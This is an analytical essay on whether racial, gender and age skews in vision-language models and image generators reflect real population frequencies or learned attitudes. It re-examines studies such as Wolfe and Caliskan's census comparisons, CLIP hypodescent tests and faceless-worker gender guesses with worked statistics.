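Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, all economists, proposed a model in 2016 in which stereotypes start from true differences and magnify them. People judge a group by what sets it apart from a comparison group. Only about one in ten Irish people has red hair, but the share elsewhere is closer to one in a hundred, so red hair comes to mind and people overestimate how common it is. In a convenient version of the model, the believed share of type t in group G is proportional to

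p(t in G) × [p(t in G) / p(t in the comparison group)]^θ

where p is the true share and θ measures how strongly people exaggerate. At θ = 0 beliefs are accurate.

If 84% of engineers are men, compared with half of the whole workforce, and θ is 1, men get a weight of 0.84 × (0.84/0.50), or 1.41, and women get 0.16 × (0.16/0.50), or 0.05. Dividing the men's weight by the sum of the two gives a believed share of 96.5% men. An idealised image generator produced the same figure from the same workforce at a guidance scale of 2, because the two formulas are identical when the guidance scale equals 1 + θ. The pictures would therefore look alike whether people exaggerated before writing captions or the sampler exaggerated after accurate training.

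Bordalo and colleagues found support for the model in laboratory judgements about invented groups and in Americans' beliefs about political opponents. In both, people exaggerated actual differences between groups, and their beliefs changed when the comparison group changed. With this model, the frequency explanation can account for exaggerated stereotypes without assuming hostility.

This account explains social workers less well, since exaggerating their difference from an even split would only raise the believed share of women. If people compared them with a group that was 88% women, the believed share would fall from 82%, but only to 74% at θ = 1. Lowering it to the 22% in some generated pictures would require a θ of about 6, and at that setting the believed share of women among the engineers in the earlier example would be close to zero.

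The two explanations are more evenly matched for nationality. Suppose White people are 60% of Americans and 15% of everyone else. At θ = 1, the believed White share of Americans is 93%, so the model turns a modest majority into something close to "American = White" from population figures alone. But if the comparison group is Europe, and 90% of Europeans are White, the believed share falls to 20%. Being Asian would then suggest that someone is American. Volunteers choosing between White Europeans and Asian Americans instead associated being White with being American. A defender of the model could reply that the IAT's other category was "foreign", so volunteers were comparing Americans with the whole world.

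Even on that basis, Latina/o people are harder to fit into the model. They make up about 19% of the US population and well under half that share of the world population, so the formula predicts that they should seem distinctively American, but surveys find that Americans see them as foreign. Choosing Mexico as the comparison group would remove the problem, but unless researchers fix the comparison group in advance, the model can accommodate almost any result.

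### When frequencies and stereotypes cause each other

According to Alice Eagly's social role theory, stereotypes form when people see a group in a role and conclude that its members have the matching traits by nature. For example, people see women caring for children more often than they see men doing so, and conclude that women are naturally caring. In 1984 Eagly and Valerie Steffen asked volunteers to rate men and women described as either employees or homemakers. They rated homemakers of both sexes as more caring than employees, which suggests that the role accounts for much of what people attribute to sex.

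Anne Koenig and Eagly extended this in 2014 to groups such as Hispanic people, the rich and high-school dropouts. One set of volunteers named the occupations in which each group was overrepresented, and their answers resembled government figures. Others rated the traits of people in those occupations. These ratings strongly predicted the stereotypes that a separate set of volunteers reported about the groups. In an experiment, when Koenig and Eagly described a future in which a group had moved into different kinds of work, volunteers expected the group's stereotype to change too.

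Stereotypes also affect who gets which job. Kumar Yogeeswaran and Nilanjana Dasgupta, whose work Wolfe and Caliskan cite, found that people who more strongly linked "American" with White people were less willing to hire Asian Americans for national security work. If employers act on this association, fewer Asian Americans will hold such jobs and appear in photographs of national security staff, and people who later form the same impression will be basing it on accurate employment figures. In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, image searches strengthened people's gender associations, which suggests that pictures can speed up this cycle.

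Regressions that include both stereotypes and workforce shares are a common way to separate the explanations, but they cannot do so if the workforce shapes stereotypes and stereotypes shape what people write. In Garg and colleagues' regression, stereotype ratings displaced women's actual share of an occupation as a predictor. Holding stereotypes constant removes the effect the workforce has through them, so the result would be the same even if the workforce had created the stereotypes.

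The cycle makes the two causes harder to separate, but not impossible. A skew may have no single ultimate origin, since past stereotypes helped shape today's workforce. What a particular model learned from is a narrower question, because the cycle takes years, while a model trains once on a fixed set of photographs and captions. Researchers can change those captions without changing who works as an engineer. They can also look for cases where the two causes no longer match, such as an occupation whose workforce has changed faster than its reputation.

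## What a match or a gap with census figures can show

Comparing a model's output with official counts seems the most direct test of the frequency explanation. Wolfe and Caliskan ran this test for the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. The models' output followed the census figures well but not exactly, and Wolfe and Caliskan took the remaining gap as a sign of attitudes.

### The state test

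They drew 108 Chicago faces at random from each of the four groups, for a pool of 432. For each state, the model scored every face against the phrase "a photo of someone who lives in" followed by the state's name. The researchers counted how many of the 108 highest-scoring faces came from each group. They repeated the random draw 1,000 times and averaged the counts. If 54 of the top 108 faces were White on average, the model's White share for that state was 50%.

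In CLIP, the Black share correlated at 0.90 with the Black share of each state's population in 2019. The correlations were 0.84 for White people, 0.81 for Latina/o people and 0.75 for Asian people. A regression covering all four groups accounted for 74% of the variation between states (R² = 0.74), compared with 54% for BLIP and 33% for SLIP. Wolfe and Caliskan attribute this order to the amount of training data.

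The actual percentages matched the census figures less well. The models generally returned too many Asian and Black faces for a state's population and too few White ones. This is awkward for the attitude explanation, because if CLIP had learned that Americans are White, it should have returned too many White faces for American states.

### Why an equal pool favours small groups

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how the gap could arise without any attitude. The pool held as many Asian faces as White ones. If CLIP's scores were pure noise, the top 108 would contain about 27 faces from each group, or 25%, for every state. If the scores carried a weak signal about population, the result would fall somewhere between 25% and the true share. In the simplest version,

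returned share = 25 + s × (population share − 25)

where s is the strength of the signal, from 0 to 1. This is shrinkage towards an even split among four groups. The table applies it to an imaginary state.

| | White | Latina/o | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (%) | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Returned at half strength (%) | 47.5 | 20 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Returned with no signal (%) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

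At half strength, the Asian share triples and the White share falls by about a third, the pattern Wolfe and Caliskan found. The high correlations don't rule this out. The formula is linear, so if s were the same in every state, the returned shares would correlate perfectly with the census. The regression behind the 0.74 also fits its own slope and intercept, so that figure doesn't measure how far the returned shares are from the census shares.

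The formula overstates how well the test works, because it assumes that a perfect model would return the population shares. CLIP's ideal score instead depends on how much more often an image and a text occur together than chance would predict. Suppose a country is 60% White and 13% Black, and one of its states is 60% White and 26% Black. Black people are twice as common in the state as in the country, while White people are equally common in both. If CLIP had learned these figures perfectly and nothing else distinguished the faces, every Black face would score higher for that state than every White face. Black faces could then fill all 108 places, even though most people in the state are White.

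Anyone could check for shrinkage using Wolfe and Caliskan's published code. Shrinkage should lower the model's share for any group that makes up more than a quarter of a state, such as Black people in Mississippi, Latina/o people in New Mexico and Asian people in Hawaii. But a general tendency to link Black people with American places should raise their share even in Mississippi. Until someone compares the states in this way, the gap is not evidence for or against the attitude explanation.

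### Do the results track racial bias?

Wolfe and Caliskan's second argument uses eight years of state averages from the race IAT on Project Implicit. The average bias of White residents correlated at 0.64 with the Black share of CLIP's results and at 0.69 with the Black share of BLIP's, compared with 0.60 for the Black share of the actual population. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that White people's bias is stronger in states that the country associates with Black residents, because that association threatens White people's position as the typical residents.

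These correlations share the same states and the same bias scores, so a difference between them needs its own test. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, warn that researchers often skip this step, and provide a free program for it. One suitable method is Williams's test, which García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives as

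t = (r₁ − r₂) × √{ (n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / [2R + m²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)] }

R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

Here r₁ is the model's correlation with bias, r₂ is the census figure's correlation with bias, r₁₂ is the correlation between the model and the census figure, m is the mean of r₁ and r₂, and n is the number of states.

Wolfe and Caliskan do not report a test of this kind, but their published figures are enough to run one. With n = 51, CLIP's values (0.64, 0.60 and 0.90) give t = 0.81, and BLIP's (0.69, 0.60 and 0.70) give t = 1.13. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 42% of the time for CLIP and 26% for BLIP. To pass the usual 5% threshold, CLIP's correlation with bias would have had to be about 0.69 and BLIP's about 0.75. So the data do not show that either model tracks White residents' bias better than the census does.

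The models may still contain something related to bias that the census figure lacks. If BLIP's results were connected with bias only through the Black share of the population, their correlation with bias should be about 0.70 × 0.60, or 0.42, but it is 0.69. With the census share held constant, BLIP's results still correlate with bias at about 0.47, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same correlation for CLIP is about 0.29, which is borderline significant. It falls short of significance if calculated from the initial correlation of 0.63 in the paper's abstract rather than the 0.64 in its results.

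Something other than an attitude could explain the extra connection. BLIP could have learned from captions to associate Black people with the South, and White residents' bias could be stronger there for historical reasons. The shape of the relationship also matters, because these correlations measure fit to a straight line. If bias rises quickly as the Black population grows from 1% to 10% and then levels off, a measure that compresses the larger shares will correlate with bias more strongly than the raw census figure does. Shrinkage that grew stronger at the top of the range would compress the shares in this way.

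The 0.60 figure has a precedent in research on people. *Exposure to Racial Out-Groups and Implicit Race Bias in the United States* (2015) found stronger in-group bias in states with larger proportions of Black residents, both on implicit tests and in direct questions. Wolfe and Caliskan's results for Black volunteers fit this finding, since these volunteers showed weaker pro-White bias in states for which the models returned more Black faces (correlations of −0.55 for CLIP and −0.41 for BLIP).

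Even the link between diversity and bias depends on whether cities or states are compared. Stier, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous...*, report less bias in more diverse cities, whereas states with more Black residents have more bias. Diversity and the size of the Black population are different measures, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a pattern across 51 areas as a fact about the people living in them.

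### How people misjudge the size of groups

People also overestimate the size of small groups. In January 2022, YouGov asked two samples of 1,000 Americans to guess what percentage of adults belonged to various groups. The average guess was 41% for Black Americans, who are 12% of adults, and 29% for Asian Americans, who are 6%. Black respondents guessed even higher for their own group, at 52%, and the average guess for left-handed people was 34%, about three times the true figure. These last two results count against the common explanation that people overestimate groups they fear or often see in the news.

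Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argue that most of this error has nothing to do with particular groups. Someone unsure of a proportion will sensibly move their answer towards a typical value. The authors also assume that people represent a proportion as odds, meaning the share inside the group divided by the share outside it. Their formula is equivalent to

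estimated odds = (true odds)^γ × δ^(1 − γ)

where δ is the odds of a typical proportion and γ is the weight a person gives to what they know. If the typical value is 50% and γ is 0.5, a group that is 5% of the population gets an estimate of 19%, and one that is 70% gets 60%.

This has the same form as the guidance formula for image generators, with δ in place of the blank prompt's ratio. An exponent above 1 moves the result away from the starting point, and one below 1 moves it closer. So whether a skew grows or shrinks can depend on a single number unrelated to anyone's opinion of the group.

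Landy and colleagues applied the formula to a survey of 11,527 people in 14 countries. Respondents overestimated small groups or underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases. The formula, which assumes that everyone knew the true figures and merely adjusted them in this way, reduced the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6. Respondents in every country overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight. But most of these guesses were *lower* than the formula predicts for a group of that size, so if anything specific to immigration affected them, it seems to have lowered them.

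Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. The general account explained the estimates far better than accounts based on feelings about specific groups. People made the same errors about the share of Americans who have a passport or own a washing machine.

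Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that people also notice and remember minorities more. In their experiments, volunteers who saw sets of faces that were 45% Black estimated the share at above 50% on average. A pull towards a typical minority share of 50% or less couldn't raise the average estimate above 50%. When one group made up 25% of the faces, volunteers overestimated its share more if the group was Black than if it was White.

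Researchers dispute the cause of that last difference. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) reject a social explanation for the original experiment, pointing out that people also overestimate how many marbles in a set are the rarer colour. Kardosh and Sklar say that a preregistered replication found the difference again.

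Whoever is right, that experiment's design is better suited than a census comparison to finding an attitude. It gives two groups the same share and looks for a difference between them, which shrinkage would not produce because it treats groups of the same size alike. A version for CLIP would pick states where, say, Black and Latina/o people make up equal shares of the population and test whether the model over-represents one group more than the other.

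### Americans as a share of which population?

BLIP's answers about who is American can look accurate or badly wrong depending on which population they are compared with. For the world population, the comparison relies on rough estimates, because no world census records race. About 20 million US residents gave Asian as their only race in the 2020 census, and about 4.8 billion people live in Asia, so roughly 0.4% of people of Asian descent live in the United States. Counting only people from East and Southeast Asia raises this to about 0.7%. The United States has about 190 million non-Hispanic White residents, and Europe has about 745 million people, most of them White, so about 20% of White people across the two live in the United States. Including Canada, Australia and Latin America would lower that share.

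| | Asian people who are American | White people who are American |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP's answers | 2.8% | 96.7% |
| Among people worldwide | under 1% | about 20% or less |
| Among US residents | most | nearly all |

BLIP's answer for Asian people is near the worldwide figure and its answer for White people is near the US one, so neither population fits both answers. A defender of the frequency explanation could choose a third population, people in captioned web photographs, where White faces may be mostly American and Asian faces mostly not. But nobody has counted the nationalities of people in such photographs, so this version of the explanation can't yet be tested.

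The result depends on the measure as well as the population. BLIP called White people American 35 times as often as it did Asian people. Worldwide, White people are roughly 30 to 50 times as likely as Asian people to be American, so BLIP's ratio falls within the worldwide range. But the odds that BLIP called a White person American were about 1,000 times the odds for an Asian person, while the worldwide odds ratio is between about 40 and 60. If BLIP learned from worldwide frequencies, something greatly exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

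### How yes-or-no answers exaggerate a slight lean

Part of the exaggeration could arise because BLIP's output was always either "yes" or "no". If the output was whichever answer had the higher probability, a face with a 51% probability of "yes" and a face with a 99% probability would both count as "yes".

Suppose BLIP gave "yes" an average probability of 54.6% for White faces and 45.2% for Asian faces, and the probabilities within each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. So small a spread is possible for portraits with the same shirt, pose and background. About 97% of the White faces and 3% of the Asian faces would then be above 50%. A nine-point difference in probability would produce a 94-point difference in the share of "yes" answers, almost exactly what Wolfe and Caliskan observed.

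The true averages could equally have been 99% and 1%. Counting answers can't distinguish the two cases, but recording the probability of "yes" for each face would. The count does show that BLIP separated Asian from White faces very reliably on this question, even if the difference in probability was small. So few faces in either group got the less common answer that the two averages must be almost four standard deviations apart, assuming a bell curve with the same spread in each group.

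The same problem affects official-looking data about people. Campaigns and researchers in the United States often use voter files in which a program has estimated each person's race from details such as name and address. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) examined a commercial file that labels each voter with their single most likely race. In North Carolina, where many voters state their own race when they register, the file's share of Black voters was 28.2% lower than the self-reported share. Errors in the estimated probabilities explained 16.3 points of the shortfall, and choosing the most likely label explained the other 11.9.

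Dong and colleagues proved that this second error can occur even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If each of 100 voters has a 30% chance of being Black and a 70% chance of being White, about 30 are Black, but the rule labels all 100 White. Better probabilities reduce the error, but eliminating it would require identifying everyone's race with certainty.

Audits of image generators have this problem whenever they use a classifier's top label, and it may help explain why Balestri counted nearly all the generated faces as White. Adding up the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its top labels would avoid the problem, provided the probabilities are accurate.

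### Faults in official categories

Comparing a model's images with census figures also requires matching the words in a prompt to an official category. In images from the generators that Gupta and Brown tested, 8% to 20% of cleaners were women. That is too few whether "cleaner" means janitors (29% women) or housekeepers (89%), but the shortfall is 9 to 21 percentage points for janitors and 69 to 81 for housekeepers.

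For "scientist", the choice of comparison figure could change the conclusion. The official figure of 48% combines the life, physical and social sciences. Gupta and Brown note that women are about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. The highest share of women in any generator's images was 18%, which is 30 points below the combined figure but only about two points below the figure for physicists.

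Some occupations have no usable figure. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, asked the image generator Midjourney for one portrait for each of 67 occupations and got a woman in 11. The US labour bureau doesn't publish women's share of occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, which rules out models and florists, and it has no category for cheerleaders. Women are the majority in seven of the remaining eight. The exception is newscaster, at 41.1%, but that figure covers all news analysts, reporters and journalists, and the share among people who present the news on television could be quite different.

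Two audits can give different baselines for the same word. Gupta and Brown list teachers as 74% women in 2023, while Kamali and colleagues list them as 79.2% in 2025, using a category that includes middle schools. Gupta and Brown also list florists as 65% women, but the 2025 table has no figure for florists.

Rewording a prompt can change the reference class too. When Kamali and colleagues described each role instead of naming it, the share of men fell from 82.1% to 65.7%. They conclude that descriptions reduce the generator's male default. But their description of a doctor was "someone who helps people in hospital", which fits a nurse equally well, so some of the change may reflect a wider range of jobs.

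Comparisons by race also depend on how researchers count Hispanic people. The US census has long asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, so the same person can count as both Hispanic and White. In 2019, about 72% of Californians were White if the count included Hispanic people who gave their race as White, and about 37% if it did not. The Chicago Face Database puts each person in only one of its four groups, so anyone comparing its faces with the census has to choose between those two figures. A model that returned 50% White faces for California would return too few compared with the 72% figure and too many compared with the 37% figure.

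Census categories also change. In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to combine race and Hispanic origin in one question and to add a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom earlier statistics counted as White. Under the new rules, the White share could fall even if the population stayed the same, and the gap between a model's output and the census figures would change too.

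Most people state their own race in a census, but a generated person has no identity to report, so auditors must rely on appearance. The two people who checked race labels for Girrbach and colleagues often disagreed about who was White, Latina/o or Middle Eastern. Suppose a generator reproduced the US population exactly, with 60% White people and 19% Latina/o people, and viewers took a third of the Latina/o people for White. Auditors would count 66% White and 13% Latina/o people and wrongly conclude that the generator was biased. Wolfe and Caliskan's state test avoids this problem because the volunteers in its photographs had stated their own race.

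Finally, most of these baselines describe the United States in a recent year, while the training images come from many countries and years. For example, SLIP's photographs went online between 2002 and 2014, but Wolfe and Caliskan compared its results with the 2019 population. The choice of country may matter little on average for gender and work, since the US and global figures in Contreras's audit were close. It matters a lot for race, because White people are a majority in the United States but a small minority of the world's population.

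### When errors cancel out

A match with the census can be as misleading as a gap. Suppose women are 16% of engineers but appear in only 3.5% of the photographs that people caption simply "engineer". If a model learned that 3.5% and then moved it halfway towards an even split on the log-odds scale, 16% of the engineers it drew would be women. An audit against the census would find no bias, because the model's shift towards an even split had cancelled out the distortion in the captions.

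Landy and colleagues found signs of such offsetting errors in people. When the researchers adjusted for the general tendency of estimates to shift towards typical values, 43 of the 98 survey errors changed direction. They warn that people who are badly misinformed about a group can still estimate its size reasonably well, so nobody would think to correct them.

Averages hide errors in a similar way. Across the three groups of jobs in Contreras's audit, men made up an average of 48.5% of the people drawn by Amazon's Nova Canvas, against 49.3% of the US workforce. But the model drew about 20 percentage points too many men in female-typed jobs and 17 too few in male-typed ones, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

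In Gupta and Brown's 8,000 pictures, DeepFace labelled 59.1% of the people White, close to the 58% or so of US residents who are White and not Hispanic. But it labelled only 6% Latina/o, against about 19% of the population, and about 16% Asian, against about 6%. It also labelled 8.9% Middle Eastern, a group that US statistics counted as White before the 2024 revision. Counting them that way would raise the White share of the pictures to 68%, ten points above the population share.

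## Experiments in which population frequency cannot explain the result

One way to rule out population frequency as an explanation is to test a trait on which the groups do not differ. Women and men in the US workforce are about the same age, so if pictures of workers make the women look younger, the makeup of the workforce can't be the reason. Researchers have also changed one feature of a face and kept the rest the same, blended faces from two racial groups in equal parts, and shown models figures whose gender is not visible.

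### Women's ages online and at work

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women appear younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos. Their main source was the Google images from Guilbeault's earlier study of gender, which cover 3,495 social categories. Three people assigned each face to one of seven age bands, such as 25–34 or 35–54, and the researchers averaged their answers. In searches for plain terms such as "doctor", women were 0.37 of a band younger than men, or roughly four to seven years, since the main working-age bands are 10 or 20 years wide. The gap was still 0.29 of a band when the searches specified "female doctor" and "male doctor", so it does not depend on how many women a plain search returns.

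The age gap between women and men also appeared in dated photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. Their ages could be calculated from the dates, without relying on people's judgments, which make-up and photo filters could have misled. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

In US labour statistics, women and men have similar age distributions across the workforce, and an occupation's median age did not correlate significantly with its share of women in any year from 2011 to 2023. Figures that separate ages by gender within an industry exist for only five broad industries. In three of them (sales, production and services), women were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, while Google's pictures showed the men as older.

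Since there are no such figures for individual occupations, women could be younger than men in every occupation without being younger overall. Suppose one occupation has 80 men with an average age of 40 and 20 women with an average age of 37, and another has 20 men averaging 45 and 80 women averaging 42. Women are three years younger in both, yet the overall average is 41 for each gender. The overall averages match only because most of the women are in the occupation with older workers. The labour statistics show no general tendency for women to work in such occupations, so the workforce remains a poor explanation for the pictures.

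The people pictured online are not a representative sample of workers, though. The celebrity collections contain many actors, and a search for "doctor" may return a model in a white coat. The celebrities' ages are real, so a model trained on such pictures could learn the ages of photographed people accurately and still be wrong about the ages of workers. The study therefore rules out the workforce as the source of the age gap, but not the population of people in web photographs. It also leaves open why that population contains so many young women. The gap was larger for occupations with higher status and pay, but the correlations were only about 0.1, so status accounts for about 1% of the variation in the gap.

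### The same age gap in text and in people's beliefs

The pattern also appears in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, categories closer to male words were also closer to words for older people, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same tendency. Some of this comes from the meaning of the words, since "chairman of the board" contains "man" and names a senior position. Even so, 0.87 is far above the near-zero correlation between gender and age across real occupations. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault argues that a pattern found in billions of words, where nobody sees a face, must be part of how people categorise each other. He adds that the causes are probably complex and are hard to trace because AI companies are secretive about training.

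Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned 459 Americans to search Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things such as apples, then asked them to estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Those who searched for unrelated things gave estimates 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought of as women's. Among those who had just uploaded a picture of a worker, the gap in age estimates between pictures of women and pictures of men was 0.84 years wider. The pictures seem to have strengthened a belief that people already held. However, participants picked the images themselves, so their existing beliefs may have influenced whether they uploaded a woman or a man.

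The researchers also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Each prompt gave a man's or a woman's name, from lists matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age that people associate with them. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it favoured older applicants, and age helped men more than women. Young women scored higher than young men, so ChatGPT did not favour men at every age. Because the names were matched, the age gap cannot be explained by the women's names being more fashionable among younger people. The test cannot show whether the model learned the gap from stereotypes, from stories about celebrities or from real careers described online.

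### Changing one feature of a face

Ordinary photographs of two groups differ in more than group membership. If the younger people in a collection smile more, a test may report an effect of smiling as an effect of age. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, avoided this by using 18,000 synthetic portraits that Liang and colleagues had already created. Liang's team started from 100 computer-generated faces and made six versions of each: Asian, Black and White women and men. They then varied age, smile, lighting and head position one at a time. For a trait such as friendliness, Hausladen and colleagues scored each portrait in CLIP as

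score = similarity to "a photo of a friendly person" − similarity to "a photo of a person"

The subtraction is needed because groups already differ on the plain phrase, which lay closest to Asian women and furthest from Black men.

Changing the race, gender or age of the person in a portrait changed CLIP's scores, even when the rest of the portrait stayed nearly the same. But smiling affected the scores more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. Scores also varied more between different faces within one group than between versions of the same face across groups.

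The results for Black women stood out most. Changing a frown to a smile raised their competence scores from the lowest of any group to the highest. Frowning Black women scored lowest on seven of the eight trait dimensions, including one made up of negative traits such as dishonesty. If CLIP's scores simply reflected a learned dislike of these faces, their scores for negative traits should have been high. The age trends for Black women were much less clear in two widely used collections of real photographs, where expression and lighting vary freely.

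*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to real pictures. The researchers took eight photographs for each of six occupations and used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, with a different face for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. This produced 480 images, and clothing, pose and background stayed the same across the versions of each photograph. The researchers showed models two versions of one photograph and asked which person earns more, is better educated or seems safer to approach.

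The models generally chose men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. Depending on the model, answers about income were close to unanimous in 59% to 79% of the pairings between groups, compared with 3% to 28% for answers about safety. When asked about income, the models often chose White men and often chose the other person over a Black woman. When they estimated a salary from a single picture, they gave men higher estimates than women, and gave most other racial groups lower estimates than White people.

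The setting of a photograph can apparently change a model's answers a lot. On a measure of how far a group's salary answers depart from the overall pattern, Google's Gemini scored 19.4 for Black people in an earlier collection of uncontrolled photographs and 3.9 in the edited ones. The two collections show different people, so the drop does not measure the effect of clothing and background exactly. But it suggests that uncontrolled photographs can exaggerate a difference between groups as well as hide one.

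Editing a face shows that the face affects the model's answer, but not how the model learned to respond that way. One model could be trained on staff photographs paired with accurate payroll records, and another on captions by people who believe men deserve higher pay. Both might choose the man whenever an editor changes a woman's face to a man's. The edited pictures contain equal numbers of women and men, but the training data can still contain every difference between the groups.

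Near-unanimous choices are consistent with the frequency explanation, because a model that always gives its best guess will choose the same group every time, even if the difference in earnings is small. Comparing Asian with White faces would be more informative. Asian Americans have a higher median income than White Americans, so a model that had learned incomes accurately should tend to choose Asian faces.

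The editing also leaves some doubt because it may have changed a person's apparent age or expression along with their race, and Hausladen and colleagues' results show that expression matters. Chen and colleagues checked for such changes and found that their main results held, but they do not claim to have removed them all.

### Faces halfway between two groups

Hypodescent means assigning people of mixed ancestry to their minority or lower-status ancestral group. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, tested CLIP for it with the Chicago portraits. They used a face generator to turn an Asian, Black or Latina/o person's face into a White person's face of the same gender in steps of 5%, 1,000 times for each combination. At each step they checked whether CLIP placed the picture closer to "a photo of a White person" or to the same phrase with the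 other group's name. The table gives the percentage of faces that CLIP matched with the minority label.

| Blended with White faces | Women, 50% minority | Women, 25% minority | Men, 50% minority | Men, 25% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 89.1 | 52.7 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
| Latina/o | 75.8 | 50.3 | 45.2 | 19.9 |
| Black | 69.7 | 18.6 | 53.8 | 10.8 |

Neither US population frequencies nor CLIP's training objective explains the 89% figure. White people are the majority in the US, so the best guess for an ambiguous face would be "White", the opposite of the result for women. CLIP's training objective should cancel out how common each label is, so an ideal model would split the halfway faces about evenly.

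Rarity could still cause hypodescent by affecting what people notice, rather than their guess about which group is most likely. Wolfe and colleagues cite Halberstadt and colleagues' proposal that people learn the features of the majority first and then attend to whatever sets a less familiar group apart. A blended face would then seem to belong to the minority because its minority features are more noticeable. Consistent with this, Lewis found that people who had seen more Black faces were more likely to classify blended faces as White.

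CLIP may also associate the White label only weakly with White faces. Because of marking, few captions call anyone White, and the faces' similarity to "a photo of a White person" hardly changed as the faces changed. It correlated at 0.60 to 0.82 with their similarity to "a photo of a person". Most of the comparisons therefore depended on similarity to the minority label. Radford and colleagues had reported that CLIP gave the White label to only 58.3% of White people in a collection of ordinary photographs, while it labelled 91.3% of people from other groups correctly. If the label fits even unblended White faces poorly, some of the apparent hypodescent can be explained without a belief about ancestry.

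The details of CLIP's hypodescent fit poorly with Wolfe and colleagues' conclusion that the model has absorbed the American racial hierarchy. The human studies they cite found stronger hypodescent for men and for people with Black ancestry. CLIP showed it mainly for women, most strongly for Asian women, and not for Asian or Latino men. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that captions describe women's looks in more detail, or that the training data contain few women from minority groups. They also found that faces closer to the Black label tended to be closer to unpleasant words, with correlations of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. For the Asian label the correlations were negative (−0.43 and −0.22), so the group with the strongest hypodescent was not the one with the most negative associations.

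Hypodescent does not always appear in people either. In *The Development of White-Asian Categorization*, participants rated many faces as between White and Asian, with an average rating near the middle of the scale. *Looking the Part* found that cues related to stereotypes influenced people's racial labels more as faces became more ambiguous. The Chicago portraits leave out clothing and setting, so those cues cannot explain CLIP's choices.

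The result covers a single version of CLIP. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports different mistakes in newer models. LLaVA-1.5 labelled 73% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian, whereas MMaDA-MixCoT often defaulted to "White" or "Indian". Defaulting to "White" is the reverse of hypodescent.

### Workers whose gender is not visible

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, used Google's Gemini to draw people at work with their faces missing or hidden. They tested four openly available models on 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The researchers then told the models to guess "male" or "female". The table gives the percentage of "male" guesses for seven of the occupations.

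| Occupation | Women in US workforce (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 7.0 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Scientist | 49.4 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Make-up artist | 98.0 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

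Anyone guessing a hairdresser's gender from workforce figures would say "female" every time. Exaggerating those figures would give the same answer, and shrinkage would stop at an even split. The results for hairdressers and babysitters therefore rule out all three explanations. They also count against a simple occupational stereotype, because people think of both jobs as women's work.

The models had learned those stereotypes too. Marin-Llobet and colleagues checked whether each picture's internal representation was closest to male or female words at each layer. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it was closer to female words in the middle layers, but most of that association disappeared before the output. One of Qwen2-VL's written explanations described flower shops as "typically associated with women", but its answer was still "male". An earlier version of the same model,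 not yet trained to follow instructions, showed a similar but milder loss of the female association, so that training cannot be the original cause of the loss.

All four models mostly guessed "female" for make-up artists, so they did use the setting. If they had relied only on how often pictures in general show men, even a slight majority like the one in LAION-400M would have made "male" the best guess every time. The share of men among web pictures of people with hidden faces might explain the result better. If most of those pictures show men, such as soldiers, firefighters and workers in helmets, a missing face would itself be evidence that the person is a man. Nobody seems to have measured that share. Marin-Llobet and colleagues leave the cause open, but note that people also tend to assume that an unspecified person is male.

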